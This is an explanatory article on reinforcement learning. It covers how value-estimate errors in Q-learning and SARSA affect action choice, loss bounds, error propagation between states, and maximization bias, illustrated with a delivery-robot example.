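# Reinforcement learning from estimated values: how errors affect action and how experience corrects them

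## How an agent learns values and acts on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts, the environment returns a number as the reward, and the agent uses many such numbers to work out how to behave. According to the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), this feedback distinguishes reinforcement learning from other machine learning. A program that learns to label photographs receives the correct label whatever it guessed, while a reinforcement learner receives only a reward for the action it took, which doesn't show whether another action would have earned more.

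Many methods cope with such limited feedback by keeping a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to, and mostly taking the action with the highest estimate. An agent can also learn without these estimates. Evolutionary methods, for instance, run whole strategies in the environment, keep those that earn the most reward, vary them and run them again, without estimating the value of any single situation. This wastes a good deal of information, because a winning strategy gets credit for all its moves, including those it never made. Sutton and Barto consider the central role of value estimation perhaps the most important lesson of six decades of research.

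### Rewards and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes a state s, the situation it faces, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The next state may be random, but its probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, which gives each action a probability in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state.

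The agent aims at reward over the long run, and most formulations count later reward for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ), here 100 steps, the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite for an agent that never stops. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ).

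The state value V^π(s) is the discounted total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and then follows π. A state value is therefore the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. In the setting that Chen and colleagues treat, with finitely many states and actions, at least one deterministic policy achieves the highest possible value from every state at once. Q∗ denotes its action values. An agent that knew Q∗ could act optimally without planning by taking the action with the largest Q∗ in each state.

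Value is a prediction of future reward, so without rewards there would be nothing to predict. But the agent needs values to choose its actions, because immediate rewards may not show which action is better. In a game where the only reward is 1 for a win, every move before the last earns 0, yet some of those moves lead to far better positions than others, and only their values reflect the difference.

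The environment gives the agent rewards, but the agent must estimate values from its experience so far, and its estimates can be wrong. The value error, e, is the current estimate minus the true value, so a positive error is an overestimate and a negative error is an underestimate.

### The Bellman optimality equation

A sum that stretches indefinitely into the future looks like a hard thing to estimate from one step of experience. What makes it possible is a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words: the optimal value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that comes next, averaged over the states that might come next. In symbols,

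Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q∗(s′,a′) ]

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward, E stands for the average over possible next states s′, and a′ ranges over the actions available there. The whole future beyond the next step has disappeared into a single term, the value of the best next action.

Q∗ is the only set of action values that satisfies this equation in every state. Someone who knew the rewards and the probability of every transition could find it by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 a worst error of 10 falls to at most 9, then to at most 8.1. This is planning, and it needs a model of the environment. A model-free agent neither has nor builds such a model, so it uses the one next state it observes in place of the average over all possible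 next states.

### Choosing by the estimates

The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest current value estimate. With each choice, an agent either exploits what it has learned so far by taking the greedy action or explores by taking another. Exploring probably gives up some immediate reward, but it improves the agent's estimate of an action whose value it may have misjudged.

The most common compromise is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the agent picks at random from all available actions; otherwise it takes the greedy action. The random draw includes the greedy action, so the agent takes a non-greedy action with probability less than ε. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-rated one 5% of the time.

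Developers usually lower ε over a long training run. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers neural-network methods, a typical schedule starts at ε = 1, where every choice is random, and falls to a value like 0.05. Other rules direct exploration towards particular actions instead of choosing among them at random.

### Q-learning and SARSA

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. The agent starts with an arbitrary value Q(s,a) for every state s and action a, except that the value is always 0 in states where the task has ended. It then repeats the following steps.

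1. It observes the current state s.
2. It chooses an action a, typically by the ε-greedy rule.
3. It receives a reward r and observes the next state s′.
4. It computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).
5. It revises the estimate, Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ, and carries on from s′.

The first two terms of δ form the target, which is the right-hand side of Bellman's equation with the observed reward and next state in place of averages, and current estimates in place of true values. The agent's estimate rises when δ is positive, meaning the step went better than the estimate implied, and falls when δ is negative.

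The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. At α = 1 the agent replaces its old estimate with the target, which works badly if rewards are noisy. A small α spreads the revision over many visits. If α shrinks as 1/n on the nth visit, the estimate is the plain average of all the targets so far, while a constant α gives recent targets more weight. A constant α can be the better choice because the targets shift as the agent's other estimates and its behaviour change.

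Because the target contains an estimate, the agent revises one guess towards another, which is called bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto give a small example of its benefit. An observer watches a process run eight times. One run starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The natural estimate for the value of B is 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B gave a reward of 1.

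A learner that uses only final outcomes estimates the value of A as 0, because the only run through A earned nothing. A bootstrapping learner adds the reward between A and B, which was 0, to its estimate for B, which is 3/4, and so estimates A at 3/4 too. Sutton and Barto expect the second estimate to predict future runs better, provided the process is Markov. It uses all eight observations of B instead of the single run through A, but any error in the estimate for B carries over to A.

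SARSA is a close relative that Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994. Its name spells out what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The agent first chooses the next action a′ by its ordinary rule, exploration included, and only then computes the error,

δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The SARSA target uses the estimate for the action the agent will take next, while the Q-learning target uses the highest estimate in the next state, whether or not the agent will take that action. Suppose that Q(s,a) is 6, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, and that the next state offers two actions with estimates of 10 and 4. The agent explores and picks the second. Under Q-learning, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and Q(s,a) rises to 6.4. Under SARSA, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and Q(s,a) falls to 5.86. If the agent had taken the greedy action, both targets would have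 been 10.

Over time, SARSA estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random actions, so it is called an on-policy method. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the values of the optimal policy while the agent follows a different one. Both algorithms have been proven to converge when the estimates are stored in a table, provided that, among other conditions, the agent never stops trying every action in every state.

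Sutton and Barto show the practical difference between Q-learning and SARSA on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a step over the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route to the goal runs right along the cliff. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route and followed it, but random actions sometimes sent the agent over the edge. SARSA accounted for those random actions in its estimates and settled on a longer path away from the cliff. It collected more reward per attempt during training, even though Q-learning had learned the values of the better policy. If ε fell gradually to zero, both agents would end up on the shortest route, so the result doesn't show that SARSA is better in general. Which method is preferable here depends on whether falls during training matter.

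### A robot with four estimates

A much smaller example is enough to trace a single error from start to finish. A delivery robot makes repeated trips, arriving each time at its usual entrance or, once in 1,000 trips, at a blocked one. At either entrance it takes the stairs or the lift, and the trip ends. The stairs always give a reward of 5 and the lift 8, so the lift is the better choice at both entrances. The robot has to estimate these rewards, and it keeps separate estimates for each entrance, which start out as follows.

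| Entrance | Action | True value | Starting estimate | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Stairs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Usual | Lift | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Blocked | Stairs | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Blocked | Lift | 8 | 3 | −5 |

The trip ends after one action, so there is no later reward to discount or estimate. The true value of each action is therefore its reward, the target is the reward received, and Q-learning and SARSA make identical updates. The step size is 0.1.

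Suppose the robot takes the lift once at the usual entrance. The temporal-difference error is 8 − 3 = 5, and the estimate rises by a tenth of that, from 3 to 3.5. The value error shrinks from −5 to −4.5. Nothing else in the table changes, so the lift at the blocked entrance, which has its own entry, stays at 3. At the usual entrance, the lift's 3.5 is still below the stairs' 5, so the stairs remain the greedy action.

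In this example, the temporal-difference error is exactly the value error with its sign reversed, because rewards are fixed and each trip takes one step. This relationship does not hold in general. The agent can always compute a temporal-difference error from its own experience and estimates, but to compute a value error it would need the true value, which it is trying to learn.

### Tables, networks and stored experience

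An agent can store four value estimates in a table, but backgammon has around 10²⁰ states. An agent could never visit most of them, let alone visit each one often enough to estimate its value. It can instead use function approximation, which computes the estimates from a set of shared parameters, as a neural network does. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network and eventually outplayed the best human players.

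If the robot stores its values in a table, a lift ride at the usual entrance doesn't change its estimate for the lift at the blocked entrance. In a network with shared parameters, the same ride would probably shift both estimates, because the two situations have much in common. That would help this robot, but it would do harm if, for example, the lift at the blocked entrance were out of order.

To train such a network, developers adjust its parameters θ so as to reduce the squared temporal-difference error,

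( r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ) )²

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the parameters, called the target network. The training program updates it only at intervals so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. The training experience usually comes from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that the program samples at random. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* explains that random sampling breaks up the strong resemblance between consecutive transitions and lets the agent get more use out of each one.

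Q-learning can reuse old transitions because it is off-policy. Its target depends on the reward, the next state and the current estimates, whichever policy the agent was following when it recorded the transition. Plain SARSA cannot reuse them this way, because its target needs a next action from the agent's current policy. Even with Q-learning, however, a replay buffer holds only what the agent has done, so a robot that replays its trips up the stairs learns nothing from them about the reward for taking the lift.

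### From estimate to action to data

A reinforcement learning agent uses its value estimates to choose an action, and that action determines which reward and next state it sees. The agent uses both to revise its estimates, then chooses again from the revised estimates. In supervised learning, by contrast, the data are usually collected before training, and a bad guess doesn't change the next example. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) reconstructs Q-learning software as much the same loop, in which a value function feeds an action-selection rule, the resulting experience goes into a buffer, and a learner draws on the buffer to update the estimates.

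How much an agent's value estimates affect the data it learns from depends on where the data come from. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With a simulator that can be queried for any state and action, a low estimate does not prevent the agent from testing an action. In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, and its own choices add nothing to them. Online learning is the only arrangement in which the agent depends on its own behaviour for all new evidence.

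Chen and colleagues also give this dependence an exact form. For any policy they define the visit frequency of a state and action together, with later visits discounted like later rewards:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If the policy is deterministic, the frequency is zero for every action the policy does not choose in a given state, however long the agent runs.

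A purely greedy robot with the starting estimates above has such a policy. It compares 5 with 3 and takes the stairs. The reward is 5 and the temporal-difference error is 0, so the robot starts its next trip with the same four estimates.

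## When a wrong estimate changes the action, and what it costs

On each of those trips the robot earns 5 points when it could have earned 8. Its estimate for the lift is 5 points too low, but it loses only 3 points by acting on it, and it would lose the same 3 if the estimate were 4 or −100. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so an error changes its choice only if it changes which action ranks first.

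The table shows what the robot does at the usual entrance with different estimates for the lift, while its estimate for the stairs stays at the correct 5.

| Lift estimate | Value error | Greedy action | Points lost per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +12 | Lift | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | Lift | 0 |
| 5.1 | −2.9 | Lift | 0 |
| 4.9 | −3.1 | Stairs | 3 |
| 3 | −5 | Stairs | 3 |

An estimate of 6 is wrong but harmless. Raising the estimate from 3 to 4.9 removes more than a third of the error but gains the robot nothing. Raising it from 4.9 to 5.1 gains all 3 points.

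A more accurate set of estimates can lead to a worse choice. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives the example of two states with true values of 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5, but they rank the states correctly. Estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3, but an agent using them would choose the worse state.

An error shared equally by all the actions in a state doesn't change their ranking. If the robot overrated both the stairs and the lift by 50 points, it would still take the lift. A similar effect helps explain the success of TD-Gammon, the backgammon program. Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that the program's estimates of the expected result were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although expert play often depends on much smaller differences. But the moves available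 on a given turn lead to similar positions, and he argues that the network misjudged them all by about the same amount, so the errors largely cancelled when the program compared moves.

All this applies to agents that choose greedily. Some agents instead choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, so any change in the difference between two estimates shifts their behaviour a little.

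### The action gap

The action gap is the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions in a state. It determines how large estimation errors can be before they might change the choice of action. Suppose no estimate in the state is more than e too high or too low.

The estimate for the best action is then at least its true value minus e, and the estimate for any other action is at most its true value plus e. The best action's true value is higher than any other's by at least the gap. If the gap is larger than 2e, the best action therefore also has the highest estimate, and the greedy choice is correct. The robot's gap is 3, so errors smaller than 1.5 can never make it choose the wrong action.

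The factor of 2 allows for errors that may point in opposite directions, with the best action underrated and a rival overrated. If they don't, the agent can tolerate larger ones. A lift estimate of 6 is off by 2, which is above the limit of 1.5, but the agent still chooses the best action because its estimate for the stairs is exact.

When the gap is smaller than 2e, the agent may choose the wrong action, but it loses at most 2e in value because only an action within 2e of the best can have a higher estimate. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) describe the trade-off that as the gap grows, mistakes become less likely but lose more value. They apply this to methods that train a classifier to imitate greedy choices. Ordinary training penalises every wrong choice equally, which can produce surprisingly bad policies, so they weight each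 wrong choice by the estimated gap.

The gap between the values of the best and second-best actions is often small compared with the values themselves, because a value adds up rewards over many steps, while the gap reflects a single choice followed by optimal behaviour. A controller that acts sixty times a second, for example, can usually make up for a wrong action a moment later, so the two values are nearly equal. Estimates accurate to within 1% may still rank the actions wrongly.

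### A bound on the total loss

An agent whose estimates don't change will repeat a mistake every time it returns to the same state. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) proved a limit on the total loss, slightly tightening a result Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987.

Their agent has an estimate V̂(s) for every state, and none is further than e from the optimal value V∗(s). In each state, the agent looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest

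r(s,a) + γ E[ V̂(s′) ]

To compute this, the agent needs the exact rewards and transition probabilities, so this version of the result assumes a known model of the environment. Let π be the resulting policy and L(s) = V∗(s) − V^π(s) its loss from state s onwards. Then, for every state,

L(s) ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

The proof takes four steps.

1. The look-ahead figure for an action differs from Q∗(s,a) only because it contains V̂ in place of V∗. The formula multiplies V̂ by γ, so the figure is off by at most γe.
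2. By the argument about gaps, the action the agent picks is worse than the best one by at most 2γe.
3. That is the cost of the current decision if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. In fact it continues with π, which adds the discounted loss from the next state: L(s) ≤ 2γe + γ E[L(s′)].
4. Consider the state with the largest loss, L_max. The loss from the next state cannot be larger than L_max, so L_max ≤ 2γe + γL_max. Rearranging gives the bound.

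A Q-learning agent has no model and compares its action values directly, so an error of e affects the comparison at full size. A single decision can then lose as much as 2e in value, and the same argument gives a bound of 2e/(1 − γ), which Singh and Yee also derive. Both bounds take the errors as given, including any carried over from the estimates of later states.

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound for state values is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.98, and the bound for action values is 2. These bounds are amounts of discounted reward, in the same units as the values, so whether 1.98 is a large loss depends on the optimal value. It is about 2% of an optimal value of 100, but 99% of an optimal value of 2.

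A case with a single state shows that the bound for action values can be reached. Action A gives a reward of 0.02, action B gives nothing, and both lead back to the same state. Taking A forever is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2. Taking B once and A from then on is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. If the agent underrates A by 0.01 and overrates B by 0.01, both estimates are 1.99, and it may break the tie in favour of B. It will then take B every time and receive no reward for as long as the estimates do not change. It loses the full value of 2, although each estimate is within about half a per cent of the true value.

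Conversely, an agent can have a small loss and still fail at its task. Singh and Yee warn about this in tasks where the only aim is to reach a goal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth only 0.0066 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that much.

Another difficulty is that measuring e requires knowing the optimal values. One can measure how far the estimates are from satisfying Bellman's equation, and Singh and Yee note that dividing the largest discrepancy by 1 − γ gives an upper limit on e. This limit can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, a discrepancy of 0.01 guarantees only that e is at most 1, and the bound on the loss becomes 198, even though an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 could never earn more than 100. Singh and Yee cite Williams and Baird for tighter bounds of this type.

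The factor 1/(1 − γ) also affects how much data a guarantee requires. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study risk-sensitive agents that can query a simulator. They calculate how many samples are enough to estimate values within a given error, and how many are enough to keep the policy's loss within the same bound. Apart from a logarithmic term, the number for the policy is larger by a factor of 4γ²/(1 − γ)², the square of the factor in Singh and Yee's bound. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 39,000.

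This penalty can be avoided in some settings. Mortensen and Talebi note that, for agents that simply maximise expected reward, Azar and colleagues had already shown that learning a good policy takes the same order of samples as learning good values, at least for a limited range of target errors.

### Adding up the loss, decision by decision

Singh and Yee's proof assumes that every decision costs as much as it possibly could. Using the actual cost of each decision instead turns the inequality in step 3 into an equation. The loss from a state equals the cost of the decision there plus the discounted average loss from the next state. Applying this equation to the next state, then to the one after that, and so on, gives the total loss as a sum over all the decisions the agent makes. For an agent with a deterministic policy π that starts in state s₀,

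V∗(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × the sum over s of d^π(s) × [ V∗(s) − Q∗(s,π(s)) ]

Here d^π(s) is how often the agent visits state s under its own policy, and π(s) is the action it chooses there. This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which researchers usually credit to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

The term in square brackets is zero in states where the agent picks a best action. In other states, it is the value the agent loses through that one decision, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. Each mistake is therefore counted only once, in the state where it happens. In the single-state example, the visit frequency is 1, each decision loses 0.02 and 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the loss is again 2. If an agent made a mistake of that size only in states that account for 5% of its visits, it would lose 0.1.

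The agent's own policy determines how often it visits each state, so a wrong ranking of actions doesn't reduce its reward in a state it never reaches, and reduces it little on average in a state it rarely visits. But a mistake can also lead the agent into states where it chooses badly, which makes further mistakes more frequent. Accuracy is therefore most useful in the states that the final policy visits. Similarly, Van Roy concludes in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* that when an agent stores one value for each group of states, the performance guarantees improve if each state's weight in the fitting matches how often the resulting policy visits it.

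The identity also shows why agents rarely come close to the worst case. An agent that compares action values loses 2e/(1 − γ) only if it loses the full 2e in every state it visits. In each of those states, it would have to underrate the best action by e and overrate by e an action whose true value is 2e lower. If all the other actions were more than 2e worse than the best, the agent would make no mistake, and if it chose one that was less than 2e worse, it would lose less.

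Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a tighter bound for problems with two actions. He assumes that close decisions are rare: the share of states with a gap above zero but no larger than t is at most c × t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants that describe the problem. The larger ζ is, the fewer states have a very small gap. Costly mistakes can happen only where the gap is at most 2e, and each costs at most 2e, so the average cost of a decision is at most

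2e × c × (2e)^ζ

The bound on the loss therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(1+ζ), while the general bound shrinks only in proportion to e. If ζ is 1, halving the errors cuts the first bound to a quarter. If every gap in a problem exceeds some minimum, the loss is zero once all errors are below half that minimum.

Farahmand illustrates the effect with a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. He computed the values by applying Bellman's equation repeatedly. Over k rounds, the largest error shrank roughly as γ^k, and the average loss of the greedy policy shrank roughly as γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 40 rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 8 and the loss by a factor of about 45.

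His theorem measures the share of close decisions over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run, but the loss depends on the states that the agent visits. The bound therefore includes a factor for how much more often another policy might visit a state than the optimal policy does. If a policy can reach states that the optimal policy never visits in the long run, this factor may be infinite, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

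### When better estimates make behaviour worse

Although these bounds all fall as e falls, an agent does not always behave better when its estimates become more accurate, as Weaver and Baxter showed with a simple counterexample.

There are two states, A and B, and two actions. Action a₁ leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B otherwise, and a₂ leads to B with probability 0.8 and to A otherwise. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in B, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to always take a₂. With γ = 0.5, the true values under that policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

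The agent estimates the value of state A as 2w and the value of state B as w, where w is a single parameter. It takes the action more likely to lead to the state with the higher estimate. Weaver and Baxter started it at w = −10, so the estimates were −20 and −10. These are far from the true values, but they rank B above A, so the agent's choices are optimal.

They then applied temporal-difference learning to data from the optimal policy. The parameter settled at w = 0.88, which gives estimates of 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B. The average squared error, weighted by how often each state was visited, fell from about 190 to 0.5. But the agent now ranked A above B and always took a₁. That policy is worth only 0.04 from A and 0.24 from B.

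This happens because the estimate for A is always twice the estimate for B. Both true values are positive, so a good fit needs a positive w, but any positive w wrongly ranks A above B. A table could store the true values, 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

The example does not contradict Singh and Yee. Their agent also takes the immediate reward into account, which in this case would correct the choice in B but not in A. For that agent, training lowers the largest error from 20.64 to 1.12 and the bound from 41.28 to 2.24. The actual loss from A rises from 0 to 0.41 but stays below the bound throughout.

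Weaver and Baxter found the same effect in backgammon. They trained simple networks through self-play and tested them against a fixed benchmark program. In about half the runs, the networks improved, got noticeably worse, then recovered and eventually won about 80% of their games. The other runs mostly improved steadily and reached a similar level.

To see how accuracy changed during such a decline, they let a network that had trained for 6,500 games keep playing unchanged while a copy learned from the new games. They estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. As the copy learned, its share of wins against the benchmark fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The error in its value estimates rose at first, then fell by half while its play kept getting worse.

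The "true" values in this experiment were those of the unchanged network, a mediocre player. More accurate estimates therefore predicted that player's results better, but they were not necessarily closer to the optimal values. The two-state example is stronger evidence in this respect because the optimal policy generated its data.

As a remedy, Weaver and Baxter proposed training on the difference in value between the two states a decision could lead to, so that learning would target their ranking directly. They proved that this method never makes the policy worse in the two-state system, but they developed it only for problems where each state has at most two possible successors.

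## How errors spread between situations, and why they lean upward

On the robot's one-action trips, an error at one entrance does not spread. In longer tasks, the Q-learning target also includes the highest estimate in the next state. If that estimate is wrong, the target is wrong too, and the update passes the error back to the estimate for the previous state.

### The error after one update

Rearranged, the Q-learning update replaces Q(s,a) with

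(1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Subtracting the true value Q∗(s,a) turns this into a rule for the value error:

new e(s,a) = (1 − α) e(s,a) + α [ noise + γ m(s′) ]

The noise is r + γ max over a′ of Q∗(s′,a′) − Q∗(s,a), the amount by which this reward and next state turned out better or worse than average. It averages zero over many visits. The term m(s′) is the error in the next state's maximum, the highest estimate there minus the highest true value.

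Each update removes a fraction α of the old error and adds the same fraction of the error in the target. After enough visits, the starting error is almost gone, and e(s,a) fluctuates around γ times the average of m(s′).

Suppose a hallway leads to the robot's usual entrance, where the highest true value is 8. The robot can only walk forward in the hallway, for a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9, so the true value of walking is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The robot still rates the stairs at 5 and the lift at 3, so its highest estimate at the entrance is 5 and m is 5 − 8 = −3. The hallway estimate settles at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, an error of −2.7.

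The lift is underrated by 5 points, but only 3 of them reach the maximum, because below 5 the stairs have the highest estimate. Lowering the lift's estimate to −100 would change nothing in the hallway. Raising it to 108 would make m equal to +100. Overrating the stairs can do damage as well, although they are the worse action: at an estimate of 20 they make m equal to +12. In general,

error of the best action ≤ m(s′) ≤ largest error of any action

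Therefore, m is negative only if the agent underestimates the best action, but it is positive if the agent overrates any action by more than the gap between that action's true value and the best action's.

### Along a chain of states

Suppose a corridor has eleven states with one action in each. Every action leads to the next state for a reward of 0, except that leaving the last state earns 1. If the last state's estimate stays too high by 10 and γ = 0.9, the state before it settles at an error of 9, the one before that at 8.1, and so on. Ten steps back, the error is 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, which is 35% of the original. With γ = 0.99, it would be about 90%. If a state leads to the faulty one only on some visits, the error passed back is also multiplied by the fraction of visits on which that happens.

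Corrections spread between states the same way errors do. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the step size is 1. On its first trip, the agent updates each state's estimate as it leaves that state. In every state but the last, the target is the next state's estimate, which is still 0, so only the last state's estimate changes. On the second trip, the agent uses that corrected estimate to update the state before it. The correction moves back one state per trip and reaches the first state on the eleventh.

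A smaller step size makes the delay much longer, because each update moves a state's estimate only part of the way towards a neighbour's estimate that is still changing. With α = 0.1, the last state's estimate loses half its error in 7 episodes, but the estimate for the state ten steps earlier takes about 107 episodes to do the same.

### Carrying corrections back faster

Instead of bootstrapping after a single step, an agent can add up the rewards of several steps first. The n-step target is

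r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max over a of Q(sₙ,a)

A correction now moves back up to n states per episode, and any error in the estimate n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ in the target. If n is large enough to reach the end of the episode, the target contains no estimate, so errors can't spread from one estimate to another.

Targets that add up more rewards are noisier. If every reward has independent noise of the same variance, a ten-step target with γ = 0.9 has about 4.6 times the variance of a single reward.

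Longer targets also depend on what the agent did along the way. Suppose the robot has learned the correct values but explores with ε = 0.1, so that it takes the stairs on 5% of its trips. The one-step target for the hallway is always 7.2, because it uses the highest estimate at the entrance whichever way the robot goes. The two-step target is 7.2 after a lift ride and 4.5 after a climb, so it averages 7.065, which is the value of the robot's exploring policy rather than the optimal one. If the robot always took the stairs, its two-step target would always be 4.5, even if its estimate for the lift were correct.

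Watkins's remedy was to end the sum at the first non-greedy action, which leaves mostly short targets when the agent explores a lot. Importance sampling, another remedy, weights each return by how likely its actions were under the policy being learned about, relative to the policy the agent followed. This removes the bias but can add a lot of variance.

With backward replay, an agent stores the whole episode and updates the values of its states in reverse order, so each update uses a neighbouring value that the agent has just corrected. With α = 1, a single backward pass corrects the values along the entire corridor. Each update is still an ordinary one-step Q-learning update, so exploratory actions don't bias it.

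With α = 0.1, however, reversing the order barely helps. The state ten steps back needs 97 passes instead of 107 to lose half its error. Replay helps more by letting the agent repeat the passes from memory without making more trips. But repeating an episode adds no new evidence, so if the reward at the end is random, an agent that replays one episode a hundred times learns only how that episode happened to turn out. Backward replay also spreads errors as fast as corrections.

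### Estimates that agree and are all wrong

An agent can't observe its value errors, but it can check whether its estimates are consistent with each other. The Bellman error of an estimate is

r(s,a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ] − Q(s,a)

The Bellman error is the average temporal-difference error for a given state and action. A single temporal-difference error also includes noise. For example, if an action earns 0 or 10 on a coin flip and the episode then ends, its true value is 5. An agent with exactly that estimate will keep getting temporal-difference errors of +5 and −5, but they average to 0, so the Bellman error is 0.

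When the Bellman error is zero for every action in every state, the estimates are correct, because only Q∗ satisfies Bellman's equation everywhere. They can still be wrong when the error is zero only along the path the agent takes. If the robot travels a hallway of ten states and keeps taking the stairs, its estimates settle at 4.5 for the state next to the entrance, 4.05 for the one before, and so on down to 1.74 at the far end. Each estimate is consistent with the next, so the temporal-difference error is 0 on every step of every trip. But all ten estimates are too low, because the lift is worth 8 and the true values therefore run from 7.2 down to 2.79. Only the lift's estimate has a Bellman error, and the robot would have to take the lift to measure it.

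Value errors can also be large even when Bellman errors are small everywhere. If a task never ends, γ = 0.99, and every estimated value is 10 too high, the two sides of Bellman's equation differ by only 0.1, because the target is 9.9 too high. Singh and Yee's limit on the value error, the Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, is exact in this case.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

The noise in the error recursion averages out, but the error in the next state's maximum generally doesn't. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 only when both are too low, so it averages +0.5.

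This is maximization bias, and it follows from Jensen's inequality, which for the maximum of random estimates X₁, …, X_k gives

E[ max of the Xᵢ ] ≥ max of the E[Xᵢ]

The maximum of several estimates is always at least as large as each estimate, so its average is at least as large as each estimate's average.

The bias grows slowly with the number of actions. With ten actions that are all worth 0 and independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. When a learner has to maximise over the joint actions of many agents, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, prove an upper limit on the bias in that setting that grows with the square root of the number of agents.

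The bias is largest when actions are equally good. With two such actions and standard normal errors, it is 0.56. If one action is better by 3, as the lift is, the bias falls below 0.01, because the worse action rarely gets the highest estimate. A large action gap therefore reduces bias in the target as well as mistakes in choosing an action.

Bootstrapping can build up the bias from one state to the next. Suppose fresh noise of the same size disturbed ten tied estimates at every step, with γ = 0.9. If the estimates in the next state are too high by b on average, their maximum is too high by b + 1.54, and the estimate one step earlier is too high by 0.9 × (b + 1.54). The bias stops growing when this equals b, at just under 13.9, which is nine times the bias from a single maximum.

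That figure assumes that every state has ten tied actions and that the noise never averages out. The noise would average out if the values were stored in a table and the step size shrank over time. With a constant step size of 0.1, an estimate keeps fluctuating by about 23% as much as its individual targets do, so some of the bias remains.

Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, used a small problem with γ = 0.9 and added random noise to the estimates each time they computed a target. With Q-learning targets, the estimates settled above the true optimal values. With SARSA-style targets, which average over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum, the noise had little effect.

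The policy in their experiment was stored separately from the value estimates, so noise in a target did not affect which actions counted in it. An ordinary SARSA agent usually uses the same estimates to choose its next action and to compute its target, so its targets also have some maximization bias. Without noise, however, SARSA-style targets approached the optimal values more slowly, because the policy had to improve before the estimates could rise. Omura and colleagues therefore start training with targets close to Q-learning's and shift gradually to SARSA's.

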